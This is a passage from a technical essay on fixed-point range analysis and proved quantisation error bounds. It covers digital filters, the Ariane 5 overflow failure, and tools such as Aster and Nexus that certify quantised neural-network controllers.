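where h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on are the values of the impulse response. Monniaux (2007), in *Applying the Z-transform for the static analysis of floating-point numerical filters*, sets out the proof that this is the exact peak and not merely a safe limit. Choose each past reading to be +M or −M, with the same sign as the weight it will receive. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the output comes as close to the limit as anyone likes. For the first filter the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. For the second it is about 14.05. The terms shrink geometrically, so an engineer can add the first few dozen and bound the rest. Four integer bits and a sign bit are enough for a filter on which interval arithmetic would have demanded ever more.

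Summing the impulse response works only for linear systems. Affine arithmetic applies more widely, but it loses information when two unknowns are multiplied. The square of x is ε₁², which isn't a multiple of any unknown, so standard affine arithmetic replaces it with a new unknown that ranges over [−1, 1], even though a square can't be negative.

An analyser can also succeed without finding the exact peak. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes filters of the second kind inside a real control program, whose output standard analyses could not bound. The analyser's developers found an ellipse that a pair of successive outputs can never leave. With the coefficients 1.6 and 0.8, their formula limits the output to ±21.2. This bound is sound, though it is higher than the true peak and requires one more integer bit. Together with other refinements, the ellipses reduced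 false alarms on a 132,000-line program from 1,200 to 11.

General-purpose tools often leave feedback loops to the user. In MathWorks' example *Provide More Design Range Information*, a program for converting designs to fixed point fails to derive any range inside a feedback loop until the user enters one. The ranges it then derives are correct only if the user's range is correct. Herrou, de Dinechin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fixed-Point Formats Determination for Faust Programs*, added range analysis to a compiler for audio software. Because error intervals can diverge in loops, they gave every signal in a loop a step size of 2⁻²⁴, a default they describe as arbitrary. The resulting audio may well sound fine, but the default doesn't guarantee anything about the size of the error.

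Most image classifiers and small controllers pass data straight from one layer to the next, so they have no feedback loop to make their intervals grow forever. *SIRA* (Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues, 2025) applies interval arithmetic to quantised networks of this kind. To find the largest value of a neuron's weighted sum, it takes the top of the input range wherever the weight is positive and the bottom wherever it is negative. This narrowed the registers that hold these sums by 22% on average. The dependency problem returns in the next layer, because its inputs all come from the same earlier values and can't reach their extremes independently. The analysis also covers only the quantised network, so it can rule out overflow there but doesn't bound the network's distance from its parent.

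### Ranges observed in simulation

Designers can instead run the floating-point filter on sample inputs and record the largest values, but the samples may miss inputs that produce larger ones. If they feed the second filter a constant reading of 1, the output climbs to 7.40 and then settles at 5. Random readings spread evenly between −1 and 1 give outputs with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Judging by these tests, three integer bits and a sign bit, which reach almost 8, seem to be enough. However, two readings of −1 followed by six of +1 take the output to 8.07, and longer sequences take it close to 14.05.

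MathWorks' *Choosing a Range Collection Method* describes the same trade-off between simulation, whose ranges are only as good as the test inputs, and static analysis, which typically proposes more conservative formats. In the second filter, the guarantee requires one extra bit.

*Verifying Fixed-Point Digital Filters using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2013) uses a solver to search for overflow over all readings in a stated range, which helps with complicated filters whose worst input is hard to guess. The search covers a fixed number of steps. With three integer bits, the second filter can first overflow at the eighth reading, so a search over seven readings would miss it.

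Simulation remains common in 2026. *Practical Deep Learning-Based Block Demapping for mmWave MIMO Systems* (2026) describes a neural network for radio receivers. Its designers increased the integer bits until accuracy matched the floating-point version, then removed fractional bits until accuracy suffered. They settled on 14 bits, six of them integer bits including the sign. In *A3D* (2026), AI agents that design circuits combined proof with trial and error. An angle lies between −π and π, so its integer bits needed no simulation. The agents reduced its total width from 64 bits to 21 by repeatedly shortening it and testing the result. They left running totals at 64 bits because errors accumulate there. Both designs passed their tests, but neither method gives an error bound for inputs outside those tests.

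Monniaux acknowledges that many filter designers think worst-case bounds are too pessimistic to be relevant. Their view is reasonable for a music player, because the input that drives the second filter to 14 has to reverse direction about every seven readings, in step with the filter's own swing, and a rare overflow would be heard as a click. Sentieys and Menard accept a small probability of overflow in systems that can tolerate it, but call for guaranteed ranges in critical ones, citing the overflow behind the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A certificate that carries safety results over to a quantised model needs guaranteed ranges.

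### Outside the declared inputs

The proof for the first filter covers readings between −1 and 1. The format has some room to spare, since y can reach 10 and the integer bits allow almost 16, so readings of up to about 1.6 still cause no overflow. With constant readings of 2, the exact output rises towards 20. With m integer bits including the sign, a processor that lets values wrap round stores y as

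((y + 2^(m−1)) mod 2^m) − 2^(m−1)

With m = 5, a value of 20 is stored as −12. The running filter overflows before its output reaches 20. On the sixteenth reading, the exact output is 16.29 but the processor stores −15.71, an error of 32 in a design certified to within 0.0073. The filter then uses this wrong value to compute the next output. The fixed-point output climbs back up, overflows again 21 readings later and continues this way, while the exact output settles near 20. A processor that saturates would hold the output just below 16, about 4 too low.

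Ménard and colleagues observe that a well-designed fixed-point system appears to behave like its exact counterpart, but only over a restricted range of inputs. In this filter, the error stays below 0.01 for readings of up to 1.6 but can jump to 32 for readings just above that. More fractional bits wouldn't prevent the jump, because it comes from having too few integer bits. The designer chose the number of integer bits on the assumption that no reading would exceed 1. An engineer who connects the filter to a sensor with readings of up to 2 has to repeat the range analysis, even though the program hasn't changed.

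## Ariane 5: a range assumption reused outside its range

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine started, then broke up and exploded with four research satellites on board. Its builders had reused a navigation unit from its predecessor, Ariane 4, with almost the same software. On the new flight path, one number in that software became too large for its 16-bit format. An independent inquiry board set out the chain of events six weeks after the flight in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at about 370 million dollars and a year's delay.

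### How one conversion stopped both units

The navigation unit, or inertial reference system, combines gyroscopes and accelerometers with a computer that calculates the rocket's attitude and velocity. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other ready to take over. A separate main computer read the active unit's data and swivelled the engine nozzles to steer the rocket.

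Before launch, each unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This step, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still. The alignment program also calculates the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses and indicates how precise the alignment is.

The alignment program kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although alignment is meaningless once the rocket moves. On earlier Arianes, this meant that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could restart it without repeating the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but its engineers kept the feature so that the two rockets would have the same software.

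The program calculated the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. palm123 (2020), in *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, an article on a French free-software site, reproduces the relevant lines of code. Like a quantiser, they divide a value by a step size *s* and convert the result to an integer. The vertical bias gets the same clamp as in the standard quantisation recipe, but the horizontal bias doesn't:

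- vertical bias: q = clamp(round(x / s), −32768, 32767)
- horizontal bias: q = round(x / s)

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, illustrates the scaling with invented numbers, in which biases from −25 to 25 fill the 16-bit range. A bias of 20 becomes 26,214. A bias of 30 would become about 39,320, which doesn't fit. Saturation would turn it into 25, and wrapping round would turn it into −20. Ariane's processor did neither of these. It raised an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program, and events then followed quickly:

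1. At 36.7 seconds after the engine started, the horizontal bias in the standby unit exceeded the limit. The specification required the processor to respond to any exception by reporting the fault, saving its state and shutting down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already stopped.
3. The active unit had sent a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data. The main computer treated the pattern as real measurements and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
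4. At 39 seconds, with the rocket tilted more than 20 degrees to the airflow, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters away and triggered the self-destruct system.

The standby unit was meant to handle random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. It offered no protection against a design fault, because both units ran the same program and measured the same motion.

### Why the conversion had no protection

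Lions reports that the designers examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of overflow when converted from floating point to integers. Protecting all seven would have taken processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, so they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

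An engineer would justify that for the horizontal bias by using the rocket's trajectory to work out the greatest horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds of flight, then calculating the greatest bias that could result. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this way. It also found that the designers had not analysed or fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off.

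Even so, their conclusion was true of Ariane 4, because its trajectory keeps the bias below the limit with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

The Board's findings don't show that the Ariane engineers had proved their range assumption for Ariane 4. They believed it, and Ariane 4's flights later confirmed it. Accounts of the accident often credit them with more. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, describe the analysis as right for Ariane 4's trajectory, and argue that engineers who have proved that something cannot happen don't need to check for it. This principle is reasonable, and any certificate for a quantised model depends on it.

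A proof would have needed a stated limit on horizontal velocity, which engineers on the next rocket could have compared with their own trajectory. The source code contained no reason for leaving the variable unprotected, and the assumption was hidden from outside reviewers by the volume of project documents. The unit's specification didn't list any restrictions on its use. The Board thought that such a list should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

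### The tests that would have exposed the fault

A test bench can't reproduce the acceleration of a launch, but engineers can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it. Lions concludes that such a test using Ariane 5's predicted flight would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software in a simulation with flight 501's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

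The supplier had rigorously tested the unit under environmental conditions beyond those it expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no reason to test against it. Garlington infers that the partners assumed Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 had similar flight profiles.

There was a second opportunity at the facility where engineers simulated complete Ariane 5 flights, with much of the real equipment connected. They had planned to include the real navigation units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of them instead. They had four reasons:

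- They considered the units fully qualified already.
- The electronics that would generate the test signals were not precise enough to check the accuracy of navigation.
- Only a model could simulate the ways a unit might fail.
- The simulation advanced in steps of 6 milliseconds and the real unit in steps of 1 millisecond, which complicated the connection.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it would have been better to give up some precision and test the system as a whole. It saw a definite risk in treating the unit as validated by its own qualification tests or by its use on Ariane 4. The first of the four reasons is the most relevant to quantised models, because the engineers used evidence from earlier tests to justify skipping the test that would have shown the limits of that evidence.

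### Disagreement over the cause

The Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, disagrees. In Le Lann's view, the conversion procedure was correct but the space for its result was too small. The right size depends on how fast the rocket moves sideways, which a programmer can't determine by reading the code, so the system engineers who specified the whole rocket were responsible for the size. If a dedicated chip had done the conversion with the same 16 bits, the flight would still have failed, and Le Lann suggests that the Board would then have blamed the hardware.

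In a later essay, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann attributes the failure entirely to nobody having specified that alignment should stop at lift-off. Only engineers who knew Ariane 5's design could have known that alignment was no longer needed after that point. Flights 502 and 503 flew with it switched off after lift-off. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a page by a research group at Bielefeld University, calls Le Lann's argument compelling.

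Le Lann is right that the missing information was about the rocket, not the code, but the Board's view was close to his. It criticised the omission of the trajectory and recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. The claim of a single cause is harder to defend, because clamping the horizontal bias would also have prevented the shutdown, and a test with the right trajectory would have revealed the problem before launch. Switching alignment off worked because the rocket didn't need it in flight, but that approach wouldn't fix an overflow in a calculation the rocket did need.

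Jézéquel and Meyer call the accident a reuse specification error. They would write a condition into the program that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum, so that anyone reusing the code would see the limit. Garlington, who develops flight-control software, doubts this would have been enough. The supplier's reviewers didn't have Ariane 5's flight profile, so they couldn't have known that the rocket would break the condition. Jézéquel and Meyer's example also has no lower limit and takes an integer as input, although the failure occurred while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer. Garlington thinks a test of the integrated system would have found the fault without the condition.

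Both proposals depend on someone comparing the software's limits with its next use. *Ariane-5*, by de Dalmau and Gigou, describes the European Space Agency's plan to take more than 40 corrective actions before the second flight. One was to record the flight conditions under which each piece of existing onboard software was valid.

Software tools can do much of the range analysis, but engineers still have to supply the input ranges. *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation*, by Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues, describes trials of two such tools on safety software for the ATV, a space vehicle. Astrée checked about 14,000 lines in just over four minutes. After the engineers added some numerical protections and some facts for the tool to assume, it found no remaining risk of overflow or similar errors. Fluctuat analysed a filter for acceleration readings. For inputs between −10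 and 10, it proved that the output stays within about ±14.08 and that rounding changes it by less than 0.00006. Bouissou and colleagues note that engineers have to define the acceptable input values again for each project.

A sound analyser given Ariane 5's range of velocities would have had to flag the conversion, but with Ariane 4's range it could correctly have passed the same line. In *Analyse statique*, Monniaux asks what an analysis is worth if people use the system outside the analysis's assumptions.

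### How close is the comparison with a quantised model?

Ariane 5's engineers relied on evidence from an earlier system instead of repeating the tests, and so does a developer who carries a model's safety evaluations over to its quantised version. In both cases, the conditions of use may have changed. If a developer calibrates a quantised model on news articles and a customer then uses it to write code, the customer, like Ariane 5's engineers, is relying on a range assumption that may not hold for the new inputs.

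Quantisation, however, changes the model and may leave its intended use the same, whereas Ariane 5 flew practically the same software as Ariane 4 on a new flight path. A comparison of the two programs would have found almost no difference in their outputs, even on Ariane 5's trajectory, because both would have failed there. The accident therefore doesn't show how much error rounding causes. Ariane 4's record was no evidence about the new flight path, and no error bound, however small, could have provided that evidence.

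The exception caused the harm by shutting the unit down. The accuracy of the horizontal bias didn't matter after lift-off, so even a badly wrong value would have been harmless if the processor had stored it and carried on. An error bound measures the drift between two programs' outputs, so it assumes that both programs keep producing them. A certificate therefore also needs a proof that no exception can occur or that the program handles every exception safely.

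Quantised networks usually clamp out-of-range values, so an overflow of this kind wouldn't stop them. But unless the developer has added a check, nothing warns the user that the input was outside the range the model was calibrated for.

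## Neural-network controllers compiled to fixed point with a proved error bound

Small neural-network controllers come closer than most networks to meeting the conditions for a quantised version to inherit a safety result. A controller reads a few sensor values, such as a car's position and speed, and computes a command, such as a change in steering, many times a second. Engineers can usually state limits for each sensor value. They can also describe the car's motion with equations and use them to try to prove that the car never enters a dangerous state.

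These proofs generally assume that the network computes exactly, because modelling every rounding step takes too long. But many allow for a bounded disturbance in the command, to cover noise or an imperfect implementation. Suppose engineers have proved that a car stays on the road even if each number in the command is off by up to 0.001 at every step. If they can also prove that each number in the fixed-point command Q(x) stays within 0.001 of its value in the exact network's command F(x) throughout the input box, then the safety proof already covers the difference, and the car stays on the road with the fixed-point controller too.

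*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a tool that generates fixed-point code with a proved error bound.

### How Aster chooses word lengths

The user gives Aster a trained network, an interval for each input, the precision of the inputs, the largest error allowed in the output and the number of fractional bits Aster may consider. Aster accepts networks that pass data straight from layer to layer and whose only non-linear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

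Lohar and colleagues explain the method with a tiny network. Its inputs are x₁, between −10 and 10, and x₂, between −5 and 5, and its output may be off by at most 0.1:

- h₁ = ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.15x₂ + 2)
- y = 0.1h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.5

Aster first uses interval arithmetic to find how many integer bits are needed. In h₂, the weighted sum of the inputs lies within ±2.75, so it needs two integer bits and a sign bit. Adding the bias of 2 gives a range from −0.75 to 4.75, which needs a third integer bit.

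The next step is to choose the fractional bits. Aster assumes truncation, so storing a result with f fractional bits adds an error of up to 2^−f. Each layer stores two results, the weighted sum and the sum with the bias added. Errors in the hidden layer reach the output multiplied by the weights 0.1 and 0.2, so by at most 0.3 altogether. If a and b are the fractional bits of the hidden layer's two results, and c and d are those of the output layer's, the error limit becomes

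0.3(2^−a + 2^−b) + 2^−c + 2^−d ≤ 0.1

Lohar and colleagues' version of this example uses a factor of 0.35 instead of 0.3 because it adds up the first layer's weights. The larger factor is still safe here.

Aster then searches for the values that use the fewest bits in total while satisfying the limit and leaving room for the errors without overflow. It estimates this total with a formula, and most of the bits go into the multiplications. If each value can be from 4 to 8, the best choice is a = 4, b = 5, c = 4 and d = 7, with an error bound of 0.098. The final result gets the most bits because its error is added to the output in full.

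This kind of problem is a *mixed-integer linear programme*, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and the constraints contain no powers or products of unknowns. The term 2^−a is a power, so Aster replaces it, without approximation, with yes/no variables, one for each permitted value of a. Exactly one of them equals 1, and the error is 1/16 times the first, plus 1/32 times the second, and so on.

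Finally, Aster sets the precision inside each weighted sum. To add *p* products with a total error below 2^−f, it keeps f + ⌈log₂ *p*⌉ + 1 fractional bits during the addition, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. It also stores the weights precisely enough for the size of the inputs, so the bound also covers the error from rounding them.

The running total may overflow during the addition, but with wrap-around arithmetic the result is still correct as long as the final total fits. In 8 bits, 100 + 50 wraps to −106, and subtracting 60 wraps it back to 90, the correct answer. A processor that saturates would hold the total at 127 and finish with 67, so Aster's proof doesn't apply to that processor.

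An overflow in the final total does cause harm. In *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits using activations that wrap round. More than 11% of the activations overflowed, and accuracy was close to chance even with 16 bits. When they scaled the activations down after each layer, the overflow rate fell below 0.012% and accuracy at 12 bits reached 86.6%. They measured these rates in experiments, whereas Aster proves that no final total can overflow for any input in the box.

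Aster's soundness theorem guarantees that if the solver finds a solution, the fixed-point output differs from the exact network's by no more than the error target for every input in the declared ranges. But Aster is incomplete. It adds up worst-case errors at every step, so it can miss a solution that exists.

### A controller for a simple car

Lohar and colleagues' main example controls a simplified car, known as the unicycle model. The network has four inputs:

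- horizontal position, from −0.6 to 9.55
- vertical position, from −4.5 to 0.2
- speed, from −0.6 to 2.11
- steering angle, from −0.3 to 1.51

The network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, two outputs and about 3,500 parameters. For an error target of 0.001, Aster took just under 50 seconds to assign word lengths of 18, 19, 20, 21, 24, 30 and 34 bits to different parts of the calculation.

Daisy, an older, general-purpose tool for numerical programs, took more than 2.7 hours. It starts with short words and lengthens them all until the program meets the error target, then tries shortening groups of variables. After each change it recalculates the whole program's error, which takes about six minutes for this network. Daisy also treats each weight as a separate variable, whereas Aster describes a whole layer with a few unknowns. Aster's solver took at most 0.15 seconds when a solution existed,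 so most of its 50 seconds went on other steps.

Lohar and colleagues compiled both results for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for any word length. Aster's version took 27 clock cycles to compute a command, compared with 178 for Daisy's.

These 18- to 34-bit words are much longer than the 4 or 8 bits of a typical compressed language model. One reason is that the horizontal position alone needs four integer bits and a sign bit. An 8-bit word would leave three fractional bits, so truncation could change the position by almost 0.125 before the network did any calculation. The output layer also adds 500 products, which requires ten extra fractional bits during the addition. At these lengths, the fixed-point version saves little memory compared with 32-bit floating point. Its main advantage is that it runs on a chip without floating-point circuits.

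### Results for 18 controllers

Lohar and colleagues tested Aster on 18 controllers from verification competitions and a standard benchmark collection. Aster found word lengths for 15 of them at an error target of 0.001, and for 14 at 0.00001. The table shows some of the results for 0.001.

| Controller | Hidden layers | Parameters | Aster | Daisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1 | 60 | 1.7 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
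| Unicycle | 1 | 3,500 | 50 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Drone, medium | 3 | 12,033 | 12 minutes | over 5 hours |
| Drone, large | 3 | 44,545 | 3.8 hours | over 5 hours |
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 1,940 | no solution | not compared |
| Cruise control, 7 layers | 7 | 2,660 | no solution | not compared |
| Cruise control, 10 layers | 10 | 3,920 | no solution | not compared |

Aster found word lengths for the large drone controller, but the chip maker's compiler could not turn the code into a circuit within five hours. Four of the larger networks had no solution when the inputs had 20 fractional bits, because the layers magnified the input error too much. They had solutions with 32 fractional bits, or when the user declared the inputs to be exact. If the inputs are declared exact, the safety proof has to cover the sensors' errors.

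The three networks that failed are small but have many layers, and Lohar and colleagues found that the networks' intermediate ranges had grown to around a billion. In a 32-bit word, a billion needs 30 integer bits and the sign bit, leaving one fractional bit. The real values may never get that large, because interval arithmetic's dependency problem inflates the ranges from layer to layer. The ranges also widen because Aster saves time by using one range for all of a layer's inputs and another for all its weights. If a layer has 20 inputs and weights of up to 0.5, its bound can be ten times the previous layer's, and five such layers would multiply the bound by 100,000.

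An analysis can fail suddenly as an input range widens. For the VCAS controller, Aster found no solution when one of the three inputs ran from −133 to −129, but found one in 16 seconds when that input ran from −130 to −129. In Aster's formulas, the error depends on the weights and the fractional bits, so the narrower input must have helped by shrinking the ranges. ReLU can make this effect abrupt. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(−x − 130) outputs between 0 and 3 on the wider interval, but always outputs 0 on the narrower one and so adds nothing to the ranges of later layers.

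The new certificate covers only a quarter of the original interval, and an aircraft may still enter the other three-quarters. A more precise analysis might cover all of it. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method related to affine arithmetic. It encloses each rounding and clamping step between two parallel lines and proves that no closer pair would enclose it.

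### From an error bound to a safe system

The 18 networks came without error limits, so Lohar and colleagues chose 0.001 and 0.00001 as reasonable values for embedded controllers. Aster's result for the unicycle therefore doesn't show that an error of 0.001 is safe for the car. That requires a proof about the car and controller together, because a small error in one command can change the car's position, which changes the controller's next inputs and its next command.

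*Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems* (T S, Ghosh and Lohar, 2024) combines Aster with such a proof in a tool called Nexus. At each step, Nexus adds the permitted error to the network's output and calculates a set that contains every state the system can reach. If the set contains no unsafe state, Nexus uses the smallest and largest values of each variable in the set to define the input box for Aster.

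Each step of the argument relies only on the one before, so it isn't circular, even though the box is calculated by assuming that the error is within its limit and Aster proves that limit only inside the box. The system starts inside the box, so the error in the first command is within the limit. The next state is therefore one that Nexus has already included in the box, and the same argument applies to every later step.

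One example is a cart balancing a pendulum, controlled by a network with 60 parameters. The cart starts at a position between 0.1 and 0.11, with its velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity all at 0. All four variables have to stay within ±0.2 for one second, during which the network issues 20 commands. Nexus proved that they do, allowing for an error of up to 0.00001 in each command, and found that the position stays between 0.07 and 0.11 and the velocity within ±0.05. Aster then produced fixed-point code for these narrower ranges. The whole process took about three seconds.

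The input box in this example comes from the physics of the system. The tool does the equivalent of comparing the assumed range with the new trajectory, which nobody had done for Ariane 5. Engineers still have to supply the starting conditions and the equations of motion, and the proof depends on the accuracy of both.

T S and colleagues tested Nexus on 12 of Aster's controllers. With an error bound of 0.001, Nexus proved seven safe and generated code for five of them. With a bound of 0.00001, it proved eight safe and generated code for seven. The eighth was a controller for a car on a hill, which had failed the safety check with the larger bound. The unicycle controller failed the safety analysis with both bounds because the estimates of its reachable states were too wide. Nexus generated code for it that is proved accurate to 0.001, but that code has no safety proof.

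Nexus reported the two largest controllers, one for an aircraft and one for damping oscillations, as unsafe under the chosen conditions. It could still generate code for both whose output stays within 0.001 of the original network's, but that code would also reproduce the original network's faults.

### Proofs for longer than a few seconds

The pendulum's proof covers one second. Longer periods are harder because small differences can grow. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) points out that the distance between two controllers' trajectories has a bound that depends on how much their commands differ. In the standard form of this bound, suppose the command error changes the system's rate of motion by at most σ, and a difference in state changes that rate by at most L times the difference. After time t, the trajectories are no further apart than

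(σ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

With σ = 0.001 and L = 1 per second, the bound is 0.0017 after one second and 22 after ten. The bound is much tighter for systems whose nearby trajectories converge.

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) start from a rule that specifies which commands are safe in each state. They prove that any controller that follows the rule keeps the system safe forever, and that the network follows it even when its commands are slightly wrong.

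Some rules can't tolerate any error. Teuber and colleagues describe a robot that can drive towards a wall or stop, but can't reverse. It updates its velocity *v* at least once every T seconds. At distance *p* from the wall, any velocity with *p* − T*v* ≥ 0 is safe in exact arithmetic. But if the robot stops one centimetre from the wall and an error makes it creep forward at a millimetre per second, it hits the wall after ten seconds. Braking earlier would only postpone the collision, and a proof that covered only one second would miss it. If the robot can reverse, it can remain safe by choosing a velocity with *p* − T(*v* + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

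Teuber and colleagues found that a published rule for adaptive cruise control was also not robust to errors in the commands, so they had to change it before they could prove a network safe. They found limited robustness in the rule for VCAS. For both systems, they used Daisy to generate fixed-point code that stays within the permitted error.

### The floating-point parent

Aster's theorem bounds the fixed-point code's error relative to the network computed in exact arithmetic. If the safety proof is also about the exact network, the argument doesn't need the floating-point parent. But if the evidence comes from simulations of the parent, engineers have to add the parent's rounding error to the bound.

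This error can matter in a large sum. The usual worst-case bound for adding 500 products in 32-bit floating point is about 500 × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.00003, times the sum of the products' absolute values. If that sum is 10, the parent's output could be off by 0.0003, which is nearly a third of an error budget of 0.001 and 30 times a budget of 0.00001.

*Fixed-Point Code Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Benmaghnia, Martel and Seladji, 2022) limits how far the fixed-point network's output can differ from the floating-point network's. In a small example with a limit of 0.02, one output was 74.8136 in floating point and 0.0106 higher in fixed point. However, the proof for addition treats the floating-point sum as exact, so it leaves out the floating-point network's own rounding. For classifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen guarantee the same choice as the floating-point network by correcting the quantised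 network where the two could differ.

Engineers can also verify a fixed-point network directly, without relying on a full-precision parent. In 2022, Mistry, Saha and Biswas did this in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* by encoding the network's shifts, rounding and clipping exactly and checking properties of its outputs. Their method was about ten times faster than earlier exact methods in most cases. But a property of the outputs doesn't by itself establish that the car or aircraft is safe, so engineers would still need a proof that includes the vehicle's motion.

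### Controllers with memory

Aster and Nexus don't handle recurrent networks, which keep an internal state from one step to the next. Rounding errors in that state carry into the next step, as they do in a digital filter. *Towards a tailored mixed-precision sub-8-bit quantization scheme for Gated Recurrent Units* (2024) suggests that this added complexity may be why researchers have studied quantising recurrent networks less.

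How much the errors build up depends on the network. In the filter with the coefficient 0.9, old errors faded. *On Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks Quantization* (2024) describes fixed-point versions of networks that multiply their state by an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate the state but not change its length. In these networks, old errors fade only if another part of the network reduces them. Otherwise, the worst-case total after 1,000 steps can be 1,000 times a single rounding error.

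Some networks are stable by design. An equilibrium network's output is the solution of an equation, which a program finds by repeated calculation. Engineers have used a related recurrent type as controllers with proved stability. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) uses the margin *m* of its networks, a positive number that guarantees the equation has exactly one solution. Rounding the weights changes the matrix in the equation, but the equation still has exactly one solution if the change is smaller than *m*. Engineers could use such a result to choose the number of bits in advance, but only for this design. The paper reports that, as of March 2026, no bound on quantisation error applied to neural networks in general.

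## Collision-avoidance and image networks: proving how far two versions differ

Aster chooses word lengths to meet an error limit, but many developers already have a quantised network, often with 8 bits per number, and need to know how far its outputs can differ from the original's. Researchers usually use two sets of small networks to test methods for proving how large this difference can be.

The ACAS Xu set has 45 networks, which researchers trained to replace a large lookup table in the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five instructions, which are to carry on as before or turn left or right, gently or sharply. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters.

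MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, and a classifier gives a score to each of the ten digits. Misreading a digit is rarely harmful, but these classifiers test whether a method can handle 784 inputs rather than the collision-avoidance networks' five.

### Verifying the quantised network directly

Engineers can prove a property of the quantised network without using the parent in the proof. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) did this for *robustness* in *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* A classifier is robust on an image if no change to the pixels, up to a stated size, changes its answer.

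One method expresses the network's arithmetic, including every rounding step, as a logical formula over individual bits. A solver then searches for an altered image that gets a different answer. If the solver proves that no such image exists, the network is robust on the original image. Zhang and colleagues credit this method as the first to formally verify networks with more than one bit per number.

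Giacobbe and colleagues found that a quantised network that is robust on an image can lose that robustness when it is given more bits. A quantised network may also lack robustness that the original network had.

For example, suppose an alarm has a single weight, 0.3, and sounds when 0.3x exceeds 0.31, where x lies between 0 and 1. The exact product never exceeds 0.3, so the alarm should stay silent. The table shows what happens when the developer rounds the weight to the nearest value the format can hold.

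| Fractional bits | Stored weight | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.25 | stays silent |
| 4 or 5 | 0.3125 | sounds when x is close to 1 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | stays silent |

Going from three bits to four makes the rounding error smaller but reverses its direction. The three-bit version is safe only because its error of 0.05 happens to point away from the threshold. The margin rule wouldn't certify that version, because the exact product comes within 0.01 of the threshold, but the rule would certify the six-bit version, whose error is 0.003, and every version with more bits.

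A proof or test for one word length therefore doesn't automatically apply to a longer one. Direct verification starts again for each version, but it works only for properties that engineers can write as a formula. If their evidence about the parent comes from thousands of simulated encounters or from test flights, they need a way to compare the two networks.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

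In *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020), Li, Drummond and Duncan bounded how far two networks' outputs can differ on any input in a given set. They replaced each non-linear step with quadratic inequalities that the step always satisfies, then used a solver to find the smallest error bound that follows from those inequalities. The method works with several non-linear functions and also covers pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its least important weights to zero.

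This method has two drawbacks for a certificate. First, Li and colleagues left out saturation and, in their experiments, the rounding of activations. Second, calculations of this type take time that grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, and memory that grows with the fourth. Zhang and colleagues say the method handles only tiny networks, with up to four hidden layers of ten neurons each.

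QEBVerif, Zhang and colleagues' own tool, covers the rounding of both weights and activations. Comparing two networks by finding each one's output range and subtracting the ranges is simple but gives poor results, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input (the dependency problem).

QEBVerif instead follows the difference from one layer to the next, an approach that Paulsen and colleagues had introduced for pairs of floating-point networks. Let w and x be a weight and an input value in the parent, and let w′ and x′ be the quantised versions. The difference between the two products is

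w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x

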